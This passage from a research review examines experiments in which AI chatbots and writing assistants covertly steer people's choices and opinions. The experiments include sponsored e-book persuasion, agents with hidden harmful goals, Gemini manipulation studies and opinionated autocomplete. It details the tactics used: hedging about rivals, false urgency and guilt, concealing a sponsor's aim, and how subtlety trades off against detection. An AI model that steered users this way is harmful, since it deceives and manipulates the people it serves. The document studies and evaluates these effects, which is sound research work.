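| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6%, then 32.4% |
| Chat, persuasion with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.8%, then 33.8% |
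| Chat, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2%, then 33.0% |

The chat format added little by itself, since the small gap between search and placement could easily be due to chance. Persuasion raised the share who chose a sponsored book by 34 percentage points over placement. On the bell curve used earlier for book buyers, that is a d of about 0.9, larger than the average effect of a default and far larger than anything independent laboratories have found for priming. Even concealed persuasion had a d of about 0.4.

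The chatbot had instructions not to be afraid of being explicit, so the 61.2% reflects something closer to overt persuasion than to a slight bias in otherwise neutral advice. The figure was 5.7 points lower with the labels, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a drop of 15 points to a rise of 4.

The experiment used five models that were current in January 2026, and Salvi and colleagues say the effect was consistent across all of them. All five persuaded people. Under ordinary persuasion, the share choosing a sponsored book ranged from 48% with GPT-5.2 to 68% with Claude Opus 4.5. No difference between models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but only about 80 people talked to each model in each condition, so the experiment was likely to detect only gaps of 20 points or more.

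### Praise for one book and doubts about the rest

Salvi and colleagues also examined how the chatbots persuaded. They defined eleven tactics, six for promoting a book and five for disparaging one. Three AI models then tagged every book description, and the researchers counted a tactic only if all three models tagged it.

Under ordinary persuasion, the chatbots used superlatives and emotional language for nearly every sponsored book and almost never for the others, a gap of 96 percentage points. They tied sponsored books to the shopper's stated tastes far more often (a gap of 65 points) and wrote 67 more words about them. They more often attached caveats or warnings to the other books (55 points) and more often described them flatly, giving no reason to be interested (42 points). They rarely made outright false claims.

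Uneven caveats were the best predictor of a sponsored choice. Other tactics being equal, a conversation in which the chatbot hedged about every rival and never about a sponsored book was about 21 percentage points more likely to end in a sponsored choice than one in which it hedged about both equally. The corresponding figures were 19 points for flat descriptions of rivals and 12 for appeals to the shopper's tastes. Praise made no significant difference.

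That would make sense, because someone choosing one of five books has to reject four, and a caveat gives them a reason to reject one. A caveat is also less noticeable than praise because a warning sounds honest.

But the comparison with praise is weak, because nearly every sponsored book received praise. With so few conversations lacking it, praise could be essential and still show no relationship with the outcome. The other results are also correlations. Salvi and colleagues assigned the chatbots' instructions at random, but the chatbots chose their tactics during the conversation. A shopper who liked the sound of the sponsored thriller may have asked more about it, prompted more personal appeals and been likely to buy it anyway. When the researchers added features of the language, such as length and confidence of tone, to the same analysis, the figure for hedging fell to 14 points and no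 single tactic remained significant after correction. To test whether the tactics themselves affected purchases, they would have to instruct some chatbots to hedge about rivals and others only to praise the sponsored book.

A table that describes every option under the same headings makes uneven description easier to spot and perhaps harder to produce. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested short additions that users could make to a query, and found that asking for a neutral comparison cut one model's sponsored recommendations from 45% to zero. The study had no human participants, and a table would still not show any option the assistant left out.

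### A book or a dollar

After choosing, each shopper could keep the book or take $1 instead. About 38% of shoppers in the persuasion conditions kept the book, compared with 33% after search and 30% after placement, and none of these differences was significant. If the chatbots had merely badgered people into clicking, those people should have taken the dollar more often than the rest, but they did not.

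Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots produced genuine conviction. The result suggests that people liked the sponsored books about as much as other shoppers liked theirs. But almost two-thirds of all participants preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, and in a pilot that offered $2, almost everyone took the cash. The chatbots were redirecting choices between books that most people hardly wanted, which is presumably easier than changing a choice that matters to them.

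The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and offered the same choice again. In the ordinary persuasion condition, the share keeping the book fell by 5.2 points, which Salvi and colleagues call modest. But only 152 people in that condition had initially kept a book, and 26 of them, about one in six, gave it up. In the search condition, 10 of 133 did. These figures include people who had chosen an unsponsored book and had less reason to regret their choice, so the reaction may have been stronger among those who had followed the chatbot's advice.

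### Agents with something to gain

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied advice that could leave people worse off. Each of the 233 participants imagined being in three situations, either all financial, such as buying a fitness tracker, or all emotional, such as falling out with a close friend. Each situation came with one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful product might have a low price but an expensive subscription, and a harmful response to criticism at work might be to blame oneself for everything. Participants rated the options, talked to an agent based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

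One agent tried to help. Another had a covert goal of moving people towards a particular harmful option. A third had the same goal and a list of established manipulation tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

| Share of decisions | Helpful agent | Covert goal | Covert goal and list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial, moved to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
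| Emotional, moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional, moved to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives 35.8% for the first figure in the table, but the reported effect size matches 28.3%. The difference between agents is large with either figure.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that hidden objectives are enough to drive harm, since giving the agent a list of tactics had no consistent added effect. But the agent without the list could still improvise tactics, and it had the user's personality scores and instructions to reason about the user's beliefs and emotions. More importantly, the experiment compared an agent meant to help with agents that had a different goal and hid it. No agent disclosed a different goal, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of having one from the effect of hiding it.

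The e-book experiment roughly separates the effect of persuasion from the effect of concealing it. One group was persuaded without being told the aim, while another was given a warning and labels. More than half of each group chose a sponsored book. On that evidence, most of the influence came from the chatbot's one-sided descriptions, and the secrecy added little.

The experiments by Sabour's and Salvi's groups both involved decisions with small consequences. In the fitness-tracker study, nobody bought anything, and participants judged unbranded products for an imaginary person. Real buyers can draw on experience and risk their own money, but they may also be tired or in a hurry.

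### Nine studies at Google DeepMind

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine studies, which covered public policy, finance and health in each of the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion, for example on a policy or on how to divide an investment between a safe fund and a risky one, and then learned more about the topic.

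Some participants talked to a chatbot that had a covert goal and instructions not to deceive, and others to one that had the same goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. A control group instead turned over cards that also argued mainly for one side. This comparison is demanding because it measures how much more a chatbot achieves than one-sided reading does.

The first three rows below cover people who initially opposed the view that the chatbot or the cards favoured, and the last three cover everyone. The percentages come from the participant counts that Akbulut and colleagues published.

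| Outcome | Cards | Chatbot with covert goal | Covert goal and manipulative tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance, changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health, changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Policy, donated part of a bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance, staked part of a bonus on their allocation | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health, gave up part of a bonus for a supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

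In finance, the odds of changing sides were 3.4 times as high with manipulative tactics as with the cards. The ratio was 2.1 in policy and 1.4 in health. In health, the chatbot told not to deceive did no better than the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training made the model stilted on medical subjects, and participants did rate it as more repetitive and less knowledgeable there. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users.

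The chatbots changed people's opinions more than what they did with their money. Finance was the only area where they significantly increased the share of people who committed part of their bonus. In policy, the manipulative chatbot changed the minds of about 18 more people in every 100 who started out opposed, but it got fewer than 3 more in 100 to donate. A change on a 100-point opinion scale is therefore a poor guide to whether people will commit money.

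Results differed mostly between India and the other two countries, Britain and the United States, with 22 of 24 such comparisons significant. Indian participants were more likely to commit money in the policy and health studies, although their existing views strengthened less often. Americans were more likely than Britons to donate in the policy studies. But these comparisons pool the experimental conditions instead of comparing each country's chatbot users with its own card readers. The differences may reflect how readily people in each country sign petitions or accept offers, so they do not show that the chatbot had more influence in one country than in another.

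The researchers also had another AI model search the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attempts to make people doubt the information around them. At least one of these tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies when the chatbot had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it did not. Yet the share of people who changed sides in the policy studies was similar in both conditions, at 49% in one and 46% in the other.

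People changed their minds less in conversations where the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more in conversations where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on outside sources. Casting doubt on sources resembles the hedging in the e-book experiment, because both lower the standing of an alternative. These links are again only correlations. A chatbot might appeal to fear more often when it is failing to persuade, which would make fear look ineffective even if it helped. The AI model that counted the cues was also unreliable on difficult cases, where it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time, and errors of that kind tend to hide real relationships.

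Manipulative tactics sometimes help. In health, adding them raised the share of people who changed sides from 41% to 55%, and in finance they strengthened existing preferences somewhat more often. The researchers counted cues only in the policy studies, so nobody knows which tactics were responsible for these effects.

### Was any of this below awareness?

Salvi and colleagues describe the influence in their experiment as "operating largely below the threshold of consumer awareness". The phrase comes from perception research, where researchers measure the threshold and debate small differences in d′, a measure of sensitivity. Salvi and colleagues base their claim on a survey question, "Did you notice any bias in the AI shopping assistant recommendations?" They then asked participants who said yes to pick out the favoured books.

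Salvi and colleagues combined the two answers by scoring each person on the share of their picks that were truly sponsored, with a zero for anyone who had reported no bias. The average score was about 3% in the search and placement conditions, 17.9% with persuasion, 35.1% with labels and 9.5% with concealment. The scores are low mostly because many people reported no bias. Among those who did report bias under ordinary persuasion, about 80% of picks were truly sponsored.

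This question falls short of the standards that Newell and Shanks set for tests of awareness. It was not immediate, because shoppers in the chat conditions first answered eleven other questions about their experience. Its relevance is also doubtful, because a shopper might know that a chatbot was selling something and not call that bias.

In the labelled condition, the researchers warned every shopper that the chatbot would promote some products, and labelled those products throughout. Yet 60% of these shoppers said they had noticed no bias. Some may have ignored the warning, but others probably knew about the promotion and interpreted the question differently than the researchers intended. If so, the 22.3% rate of reported bias in the ordinary persuasion condition underestimates how many people suspected the chatbot's aim.

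The d′ calculation that perception researchers use can also be applied to these answers, with the placement condition standing in for blank trials. When there was persuasion, 22.3% of people said yes, compared with 10.7% when there was none. That gives a d′ of about 0.48, so an unbiased judge with the same information would be right about 59% of the time. In the grammar experiments, a d′ of 0.11 was enough to cast doubt on whether the words were unseen. By that standard, the persuasion would be far from subliminal, even though most shoppers failed to report it. For concealed persuasion, d′ was about 0.19 and the difference in yes answers could be due to chance, but the few people who did report bias identified the right books much more accurately than people in the placement condition did. The comparison is rough because the placement chatbot also favoured sponsored books by showing them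 first.

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reported a very different detection rate in an earlier experiment. For ten minutes, 528 British participants asked GPT-4 about two novels by Haruki Murakami. The chatbot secretly favoured *Norwegian Wood* for half of them and *Kafka on the Shore* for the others. Afterwards, participants could earn £2 for saying correctly whether the chatbot had tried to influence them and in which direction. About 61% said that it had, and 96% of those named the right book. Allowing for lucky guesses, about 57% had detected the steering.

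Detection was probably easier because the participants had only two books to compare, had a financial reason to think hard, and had been told that the chatbot served a seller who preferred to sell some books over others. The same kind of influence can therefore look mostly hidden or mostly visible, depending on the set-up and on how the researchers ask about it.

The steering worked even on people who noticed it. Across the whole experiment, about 36% of choices would have gone the other way if the chatbot had favoured the other book, and the effect was clear among those who correctly named the favoured title. It may have been a little weaker in that group, but there was little evidence of a difference. The purchase was imaginary, and Werner and colleagues had no neutral chatbot for comparison. The 36% therefore measures the difference between pushing people towards one book and pushing them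 towards the other, and the effect of a single push would be nearer half that.

The other studies measured awareness less directly. Sabour's group did not ask people whether the agent had an ulterior motive, but in the financial situations, 13% of those who met the agent with a covert goal raised the possibility unprompted, as did 29% of those whose agent also had the list of tactics. Unprompted comments are the weakest test of awareness, as the walking experiments showed. Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to rate how balanced the chatbot had been. In policy and finance, the average rating was between 3.5 and 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly above neutral, although the chatbot had argued one side throughout.

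All these measures concern the source's aim or fairness. None of the three larger studies asked people how much the conversation had changed their own choice, so none shows that people were unaware of the influence. In principle, a study could easily test this by comparing people's answers with the measured effect. Judging by the gap between the persuasion and placement conditions, about 34 in every 100 shoppers chose a sponsored book because of the persuasion. If only 10 in 100 said that the chatbot's descriptions had changed their choice, many of the others must have been mistaken, though nobody could say which ones.

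*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a better way to measure whether people notice persuasion. Participants could flag a manipulative message as soon as it appeared, which removes the delay in reporting. The researchers separately recorded whether participants went along with the chatbot, so recognizing manipulation is not confused with resisting it. However, this method reintroduces the observer paradox, because a flag button prompts suspicion that an ordinary app would not.

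### What hiding costs

A persuader who wants to stay unnoticed has to give up some persuasive power. In the e-book experiment, instructing the chatbot to be subtle reduced the share of people who reported bias from 22.3% to 14.6%, and the share who chose a sponsored book from 61.2% to 40.7%. The chatbot kept the sponsorship secret in both conditions, but it couldn't push as hard when it had to be subtle.

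The chatbots became less persuasive mainly because they steered less. They wrote only 29 extra words about sponsored books, compared with 67 before. The gap in caveats shrank from 55 points to 38, and the chatbots almost stopped using flat descriptions of rivals as a tactic. When Salvi and colleagues adjusted for tactics and language together, nearly all of the difference in persuasion disappeared, but this estimate is imprecise and has the same weakness as their other correlations.

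Concealment was a poor trade for the sponsor even if only unnoticed sales mattered. Under ordinary persuasion, at least 39% of shoppers must have chosen a sponsored book without reporting bias, because 61.2% chose one and only 22.3% reported bias. Under concealment, that share was at most 40.7%, and it would have been that high only if nobody who reported bias chose a sponsored book. If reporting bias and choosing a sponsored book were unrelated, the shares would be about 48% under ordinary persuasion and 35% under concealment.

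There are hints of the same pattern elsewhere. In the financial situations in Sabour's experiment, the list of tactics made more people spontaneously suspicious but did not lead to more harmful choices. Each group had fewer than 40 people, however, so the increase in suspicion amounts to about six people. The aggressive dark patterns described earlier sold more than the mild ones but made customers angry.

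A company might still prefer subtlety if it expects customers to find out eventually, or if a regulator is reading the transcripts. Subtlety may also come to reduce sales by less, and the reduction already seemed to vary between models. With Gemini 3 Pro, the instruction to be subtle lowered the share of people choosing a sponsored book from 63% to 51%, while with DeepSeek v3.2 it fell from 64% to 29%, hardly more than with placement alone. Each figure rests on about 80 people, so the difference between the models could be partly luck. But the experiment reflects early 2026, with almost no effort put into making concealed selling more effective. It used general-purpose models that followed a single set of instructions and had not been trained to sell discreetly.

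### Small stakes and closed browsers

The participants in these studies were mostly paid volunteers from online panels, and each attended a single session. Salvi's shoppers were regular e-book readers, and 62% were women. Panel members have some reason to go along with whatever a task presents, and some practice at guessing what researchers want. Repeated use could change the results in either direction, since a person who has talked to an assistant for months may trust it more or may have learned how it tends to respond.

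Other features of the experiments probably made the chatbots look weaker than a commercial system would be. The e-book researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so the chatbot often had to promote a book that did not suit the reader, whereas an advertiser would try to match products to people.

The researchers also ruled out the easiest defence, which is to check elsewhere. Salvi and colleagues asked shoppers not to look up the books, and Google DeepMind's participants were not allowed to leave the browser window, partly because the charities and funds were invented. These controls were sensible, but they meant that nobody could check a caveat against a review site or search for an option the chatbot had left out. Outside the laboratory, people spending their own money can do both. None of these experiments measured how often they do so when an assistant has already given them an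 answer.

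## Suggested wording, repetition and borrowed judgements

Shoppers could treat advice from the chatbots that sold e-books as somebody else's opinion, but a writing assistant's words go into the user's own sentences. For example, when someone pauses while writing an email about a school policy, the assistant may suggest the rest of the sentence in grey. If they press the tab key to accept it, they express a view that came from a language model, and readers will assume it is theirs.

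Writers are aware of the stimulus, because the suggestion appears in plain view, but they may not know that the suggestions favour one side or that their own opinion has moved. Experimenters have asked people about both, which the larger studies of covert product steering did not do.

### An assistant with an opinion

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to answer a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant that offered to continue their text about a second and a half after they stopped typing. It was based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The researchers gave the model hidden instructions to argue to one group of assisted writers that social media is good for society, and to the other group that it is bad.

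People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue in favour of social media, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. The assistants also shifted answers to a later survey, but by less. Among unaided writers, 35% said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those with the favourable assistant (d = 0.22). The critical assistant shifted answers about as much the other way (d = 0.19). The effect on the writing was about d = 0.5, so people probably accepted some sentences they did not quite believe.

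This assistant kept to its slant more consistently than an ordinary one would. In early tests, the model's suggestions agreed with writers who argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers inserted a second hidden reminder just before each writer's latest sentence. A model with a mild, unintended slant would presumably produce suggestions that match the writer's view more often.

Several of the same researchers then ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people and again found that opinions moved towards the assistant's position (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, *Science Advances*, March 2026). According to Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote a short essay on standardized testing in schools.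 Some wrote unaided, some had an assistant that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, and others had no assistant but read the AI's arguments as a list before they started. The survey afterwards mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to disguise its purpose. On a five-point scale, people who had used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who had written unaided. Reading the list had a weaker effect.

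In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people. Weeks later, these people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Some used an assistant that leaned left on some topics and right on others. Their opinions moved towards the assistant's position, while the control group's did not move.

If answers had a standard deviation of 1 to 1.3 points, a difference of half a point or slightly less is a d of roughly 0.35 to 0.45. That effect is far larger than independent laboratories have found for social priming, but the assistant also supplied arguments about the very question the survey asked.

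### What the writers noticed

About three-quarters of the people who received biased suggestions in the 2026 experiments called them "reasonable and balanced", as Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports. Most also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking. In the 2023 experiment, 10% of people whose views matched the assistant's noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose views differed.

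The question is poor because suggestions can be reasonable without being balanced. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people straight after a similar task while replaying their writing session on screen. This comes close to the prompt, specific questioning that Newell and Shanks recommend. One person had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but ended up accepting suggested criticisms of it. "No matter how negative the suggestions were, they weren't wrong," this person said. Someone who thinks that way has noticed the slant but might still tick "reasonable and balanced".

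Another problem with the 10% figure is that Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for opinions before the task, so they classified people by what they later remembered having thought. The assistant had slightly shifted those memories too, as happened with Nisbett and Wilson's essay writers, so some of the people whose views "matched" may have held different views before the task.

It is even harder to show that people were unaware of the influence. In 2023, the favourable assistant produced about 10 extra supporters of social media per 100 people. About 20% of users who disagreed with their assistant, and 34% of those who agreed with it, said that it had inspired or changed their thinking. If only a few people changed their minds, they may all have known it, but if everybody moved slightly, most did not know. The average effect is consistent with both possibilities. The second 2026 experiment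 recorded each person's opinion beforehand, so its researchers could distinguish between them by comparing how far each person moved with what that person said about being influenced.

The researchers also tested warnings in that experiment. They told some participants about the bias in the suggestions before they wrote, and told others immediately afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying "Nothing helped." If the experiment divided people evenly into four groups, it would probably have detected a warning that removed well over half of the shift, but could easily have missed one that removed a quarter.

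The labels on sponsored e-books had a similarly weak effect. People who see a warning learn that the suggestions favour one side, but not what the other side's arguments are or how far their own views have moved.

### Do people persuade themselves?

Williams-Ceci and colleagues attribute part of the shift to people putting the assistant's views into their own writing. Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the study, gave Dolan three possible explanations. People may change their stated opinion to match what they wrote, because a mismatch is uncomfortable (*cognitive dissonance*). They may infer from what they wrote that they must believe it (*self-perception*). Or writing a one-sided essay may make that side's arguments the easiest to recall when they answer the survey (*biased scanning*). The experiments could not distinguish between these explanations.

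About 30% of the people given an assistant in the first 2026 experiment accepted none of its words, and their attitudes also shifted towards its position. Because they chose to reject the suggestions, they may have differed from the control group from the start. But in 2023, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true in 2026, those who accepted nothing would have started further from the assistant's position than average, so a starting difference would be less likely to explain their shift.

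Their shift rules out the idea that people come to believe only the sentences they accept, but it does not rule out self-persuasion, because someone can reject a suggestion's wording and still write about its subject. One person Bhat and colleagues interviewed would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the suggestions. Two others disliked the assistant's suggestions and wrote counterarguments, so the suggestions still influenced what their essays were about.

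Bhat and colleagues then analysed 1,291 writing sessions. If a person saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that they also wrote about it in their own words were 1.65 times as high. That figure probably overstates the assistant's influence, because the assistant continues whatever the writer has begun, and somebody already writing about addiction would receive more suggestions about it. Comparing the groups avoids this problem. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than unaided writers did, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. On average, users took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7% sooner, apparently because reading suggestions took up much of the time they saved.

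The best evidence for self-persuasion is that the assistant had a stronger effect than the list of arguments. But the two differed in other ways. People saw the list once, before writing, while the suggestions appeared one at a time, just when the writer had stopped to think. The suggestions may well also have repeated the same few points. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the paper, concluded only that the information in the suggestions does not fully explain the shift, which is all the comparison can show. A better test would give everyone the same suggestions at the same moments and disable the accept key for half the participants.

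Until somebody runs that test, the simplest explanation is that people read mostly one side of an argument while deciding what to say. Biased search rankings appear to work in much the same way. Writing may well add to the effect, but nobody has measured how much.

### Borrowing an AI's judgement

People can also absorb an AI's bias without writing anything. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed people sets of twelve faces for half a second and asked whether each set was more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were sad. The researchers had trained an image-recognition program on the answers of 50 earlier participants, which were inconsistent and slightly biased, with "sad" chosen 53% of the time. The program exaggerated this bias and answered "sad" about 65% of the time.

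Fifty new participants judged each set, saw the program's answer and could then change their answer. When the program disagreed, they did so on 33% of trials. Three other groups of 50 saw other people's answers, the program's answers labelled as a person's, or a person's answers labelled as the program's.

| Answers came from | Participants thought they came from | Changed their answer after a disagreement | Rise in their own first answers of "sad" |
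|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 6.4 points |
| AI | A person | 17% | 3.9 points |
| People | AI | 32% | 2.5 points |
| People | A person | 11% | 0.9 points (not significant) |

The last column counts only answers people gave before seeing anyone else's answer to the same set, so direct copying cannot explain the rise. With the AI, the share of "sad" answers grew from 51% in the first block of 50 trials to 61% in the sixth. The participants had learned the AI's bias and were applying it to new faces.

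Whether people switched an answer depended mostly on the label. Switching is deliberate, so people notice it, but the gradual change in their first answers is easier to miss. Glickman and Sharot tested awareness in another experiment, in which 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. One algorithm was accurate, one overstated the figure by about 25 points on average, and one was erratic. After working with the biased algorithm, people gave estimates about 2 points higher than before. Working with the accurate algorithm made their estimates more accurate.

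Participants said that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although Glickman and Sharot calculate that the two had equal influence. This suggests that people underestimate how much a biased AI affects them, but not that they think it had no effect. The calculation puts a change in bias and a change in accuracy on a common scale, so "equal" is approximate. Glickman and Sharot also point out that it can be rational to learn from a program that seems better than oneself at a task.

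It is less clear how long such changes last. In the face experiment, the program kept giving answers until the end. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes an experiment in which people classified images of tissue samples with biased recommendations from a fictitious AI, then repeated its errors when they did the same task alone.

Glickman and Sharot found something similar with pictures. People chose which of six individuals was most likely to be a financial manager, then looked at AI-generated portraits of financial managers, 85% of them white men. Afterwards, they chose a white man 38% of the time, up from 32%. People who looked at abstract patterns instead showed no such rise. These were all short-term tests, and Glickman and Sharot say further research must establish whether the bias lasts.

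In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, AI recommendations strengthened or reversed people's stereotyped judgements of men and women, depending on which way the recommendations leaned. But the experimenters measured those judgements while people could still see the recommendations, so some of the change may have been people simply agreeing with the AI.

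### Statements that seem truer the second time

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, even though repetition adds no evidence. Psychologists call this the *illusory truth effect*. The usual explanation is that a repeated statement is easier to process, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. They consciously read the statement both times, though they may not notice how it influences them.

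Unlike social priming, this effect has a good record. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They found signs that small studies had inflated the average, and after correcting for this they estimated an effect of 0.37 on a scale almost identical to d. They filled in missing statistics for many studies, but even their most extreme assumptions kept the estimate between 0.35 and 0.44. Most studies were not preregistered, though the better-conducted ones did not give significantly different results.

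The effect varies a lot. Based on the variances that Ye and colleagues report, true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.45, so around one in five would be zero or negative. The effect depends partly on what people do when they first see the statement.

*The Trajectory of Truth* (Henderson, Simons and Barr, 2021) measured how quickly the effect fades. It was a Registered Report, so a journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected any data. First, 567 British participants sorted 64 obscure trivia statements, such as the false claim that a galactic year lasts 2,500 Earth years, by topic. They then rated some of these statements, mixed with new ones, from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true). They gave ratings immediately and again after a day, a week and a month, with different statements each time.

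| Time since first reading | Repeated statements | New statements | Difference | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.80 | 4.12 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| One day | 4.53 | 4.14 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| One week | 4.41 | 4.14 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| One month | 4.28 | 4.14 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The effect was still detectable after a month, but it had shrunk by about four-fifths. Even at its strongest, it moved the average rating from "can't tell" to slightly on the side of true. Henderson and colleagues chose statements that hardly anyone could judge, and they caution that the results may not extend to subjects people have strong beliefs about.

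The evidence that repetition makes political opinions seem truer is weaker than many citations suggest. Around 55 articles cite a 1989 study as showing this effect for opinions, but Riesthuis and Woods (2023), in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, point out that its key result fell short of statistical significance. They ran three experiments with 552 people and found that repetition made social and political opinions seem truer, as it did facts, when participants first sorted the statements by topic. When participants instead first judged whether each statement was a fact or an opinion, there was no evidence of an effect for the statements they recognised as opinions.

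Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit for advertising claims in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*. Repeated claims seemed truer, except when people had concentrated on accuracy when they first read them. Repetition therefore seems most likely to work on an obscure factual claim that somebody reads while thinking about something else. In politics, this might be a made-up crime figure in a paragraph about housing, rather than the opinion that a party is unfit to govern.

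### What a daily assistant could add

An assistant that someone uses every day has many chances to repeat a claim, and people often use one without thinking about accuracy, which makes repetition more likely to increase belief. Someone who asks for a shorter version of a report, for example, is thinking about length, not about whether each figure is correct. Daily repetition could keep a claim almost as believable as it was just after being repeated, instead of letting the effect fade over a month.

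More repetitions would probably raise belief further, but by less each time. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 9 times in one experiment and up to 27 times in another. Perceived truth kept rising, but the second encounter made the largest difference. (Familiarity can also make people like something more, which is a separate effect.)

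None of this shows what months of use would do. Hassan and Barber used lists of trivia, and the 2026 writing experiments measured only the assistant's short-term effects. To find out, researchers would have to give people assistants that repeat different claims for several months, then test their beliefs some time after the last repetition. The assistant would also have to stay consistent. A company could instruct it to do so, but it might not happen by accident.

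Some of the repetition could come from other people, because text that an assistant suggests to one person reaches others in emails and posts. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models a network in which an AI slightly alters the messages of 60% of users. In the most extreme case, the long-run average opinion moved 8.9 times as far as the AI's average one-off bias. The amplification was greatest when the simulated users were easily swayed by one another. These results show what could happen if people behaved like the model, and were not measured in people.

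### Why "delve" is not a belief

AI models seem to be changing how people talk. ChatGPT used to favour certain words, most famously "delve", which became more common in scientific abstracts soon after its release. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) reports the same pattern in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube. Speakers often read talks from a script that ChatGPT may have helped write, so the researchers also collected 1.4 million podcast episodes and kept only those their software classified as spontaneous conversation. They found a measurable influence there too.

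These recordings cannot show whether a particular speaker got the word from ChatGPT, from an article written with it, or from a colleague. Nobody asked the speakers whether they had noticed picking it up, so that is also unknown. Still, people pick up vocabulary from those around them all the time, usually without deciding to, and it would be surprising if they did not also pick it up from AI-generated text.

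People can start using a word like "delve" without changing their beliefs, because the word doesn't express a position. Two people who use it can still disagree about the death penalty. The writing experiments could measure a change in belief because they asked people their views on a question on which the assistant had taken a side. Podcasts contain no such question and have no control group.

Words that carry a judgement would be more worrying. If a model always called one tax "relief" and another a "burden", and its users started to do the same, they might be adopting an argument along with the words. Researchers would still have to check whether those users' views on tax had changed. "Delve" at least allows a better test of where the vocabulary comes from, because GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, has a much weaker preference for it. If the models caused the word's rise in speech, it should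 eventually become less common in podcasts.

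## Rapport, flattery and imitation

People may be picking up "delve" from chatbots, but the influence also runs the other way. Someone who types "lol" may get "LOL" in reply. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of emotional support from AI, ten participants liked it when the AI adopted a certain style or addressed them with terms such as "mate" and "brother".

The worry is that people will come to like a chatbot that mirrors their language and mood, and then do what it suggests. Flattery and agreement might work the same way. The stimulus isn't hidden, since the user reads every word, but they may not notice the mirroring, realise that a warm feeling affected their choice, or know that a company designed the chatbot's warmth to sell something. This fear also comes up in the European debate about which AI techniques to ban.

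For the argument to hold, imitation or flattery must produce liking, and that liking must change decisions. Much of the research measures only liking.

### Copying how someone moves

Most experiments on imitation concern posture and gesture. John Bargh, whose walking experiment failed to replicate, also helped popularize the idea that people like those who imitate them. In Chartrand and Bargh (1999), *The chameleon effect*, an accomplice and a participant took turns describing photographs for 15 minutes. The accomplice discreetly copied some participants' posture and movements. Those participants liked the accomplice more than the others did (6.62 versus 5.91 on a scale from 1 to 9, according to a psychology blog's summary, *Chameleon Effect*) and thought the conversation went more smoothly.

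Later writers extended the claim from liking to behaviour. A 2010 review, *The social brain*, treats it as established that people give more to charity after someone has covertly imitated them, and that such effects vanish if they notice the imitation. In a cosmetics shop, customers spent more when the salesperson copied their movements. However, they also spent more with a salesperson who stood still than with one who did the opposite of what they did, so odd behaviour that put customers off may explain some of the differences.

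Wicher, Farmer and Hamilton (2023), in *Cognitive mechanisms of being imitated*, point out that all such experiments share a weakness, because the accomplice has to know whom to copy and may smile more or sound friendlier while copying. Doyen and colleagues found a similar problem, in that experimenters' expectations changed how fast people walked.

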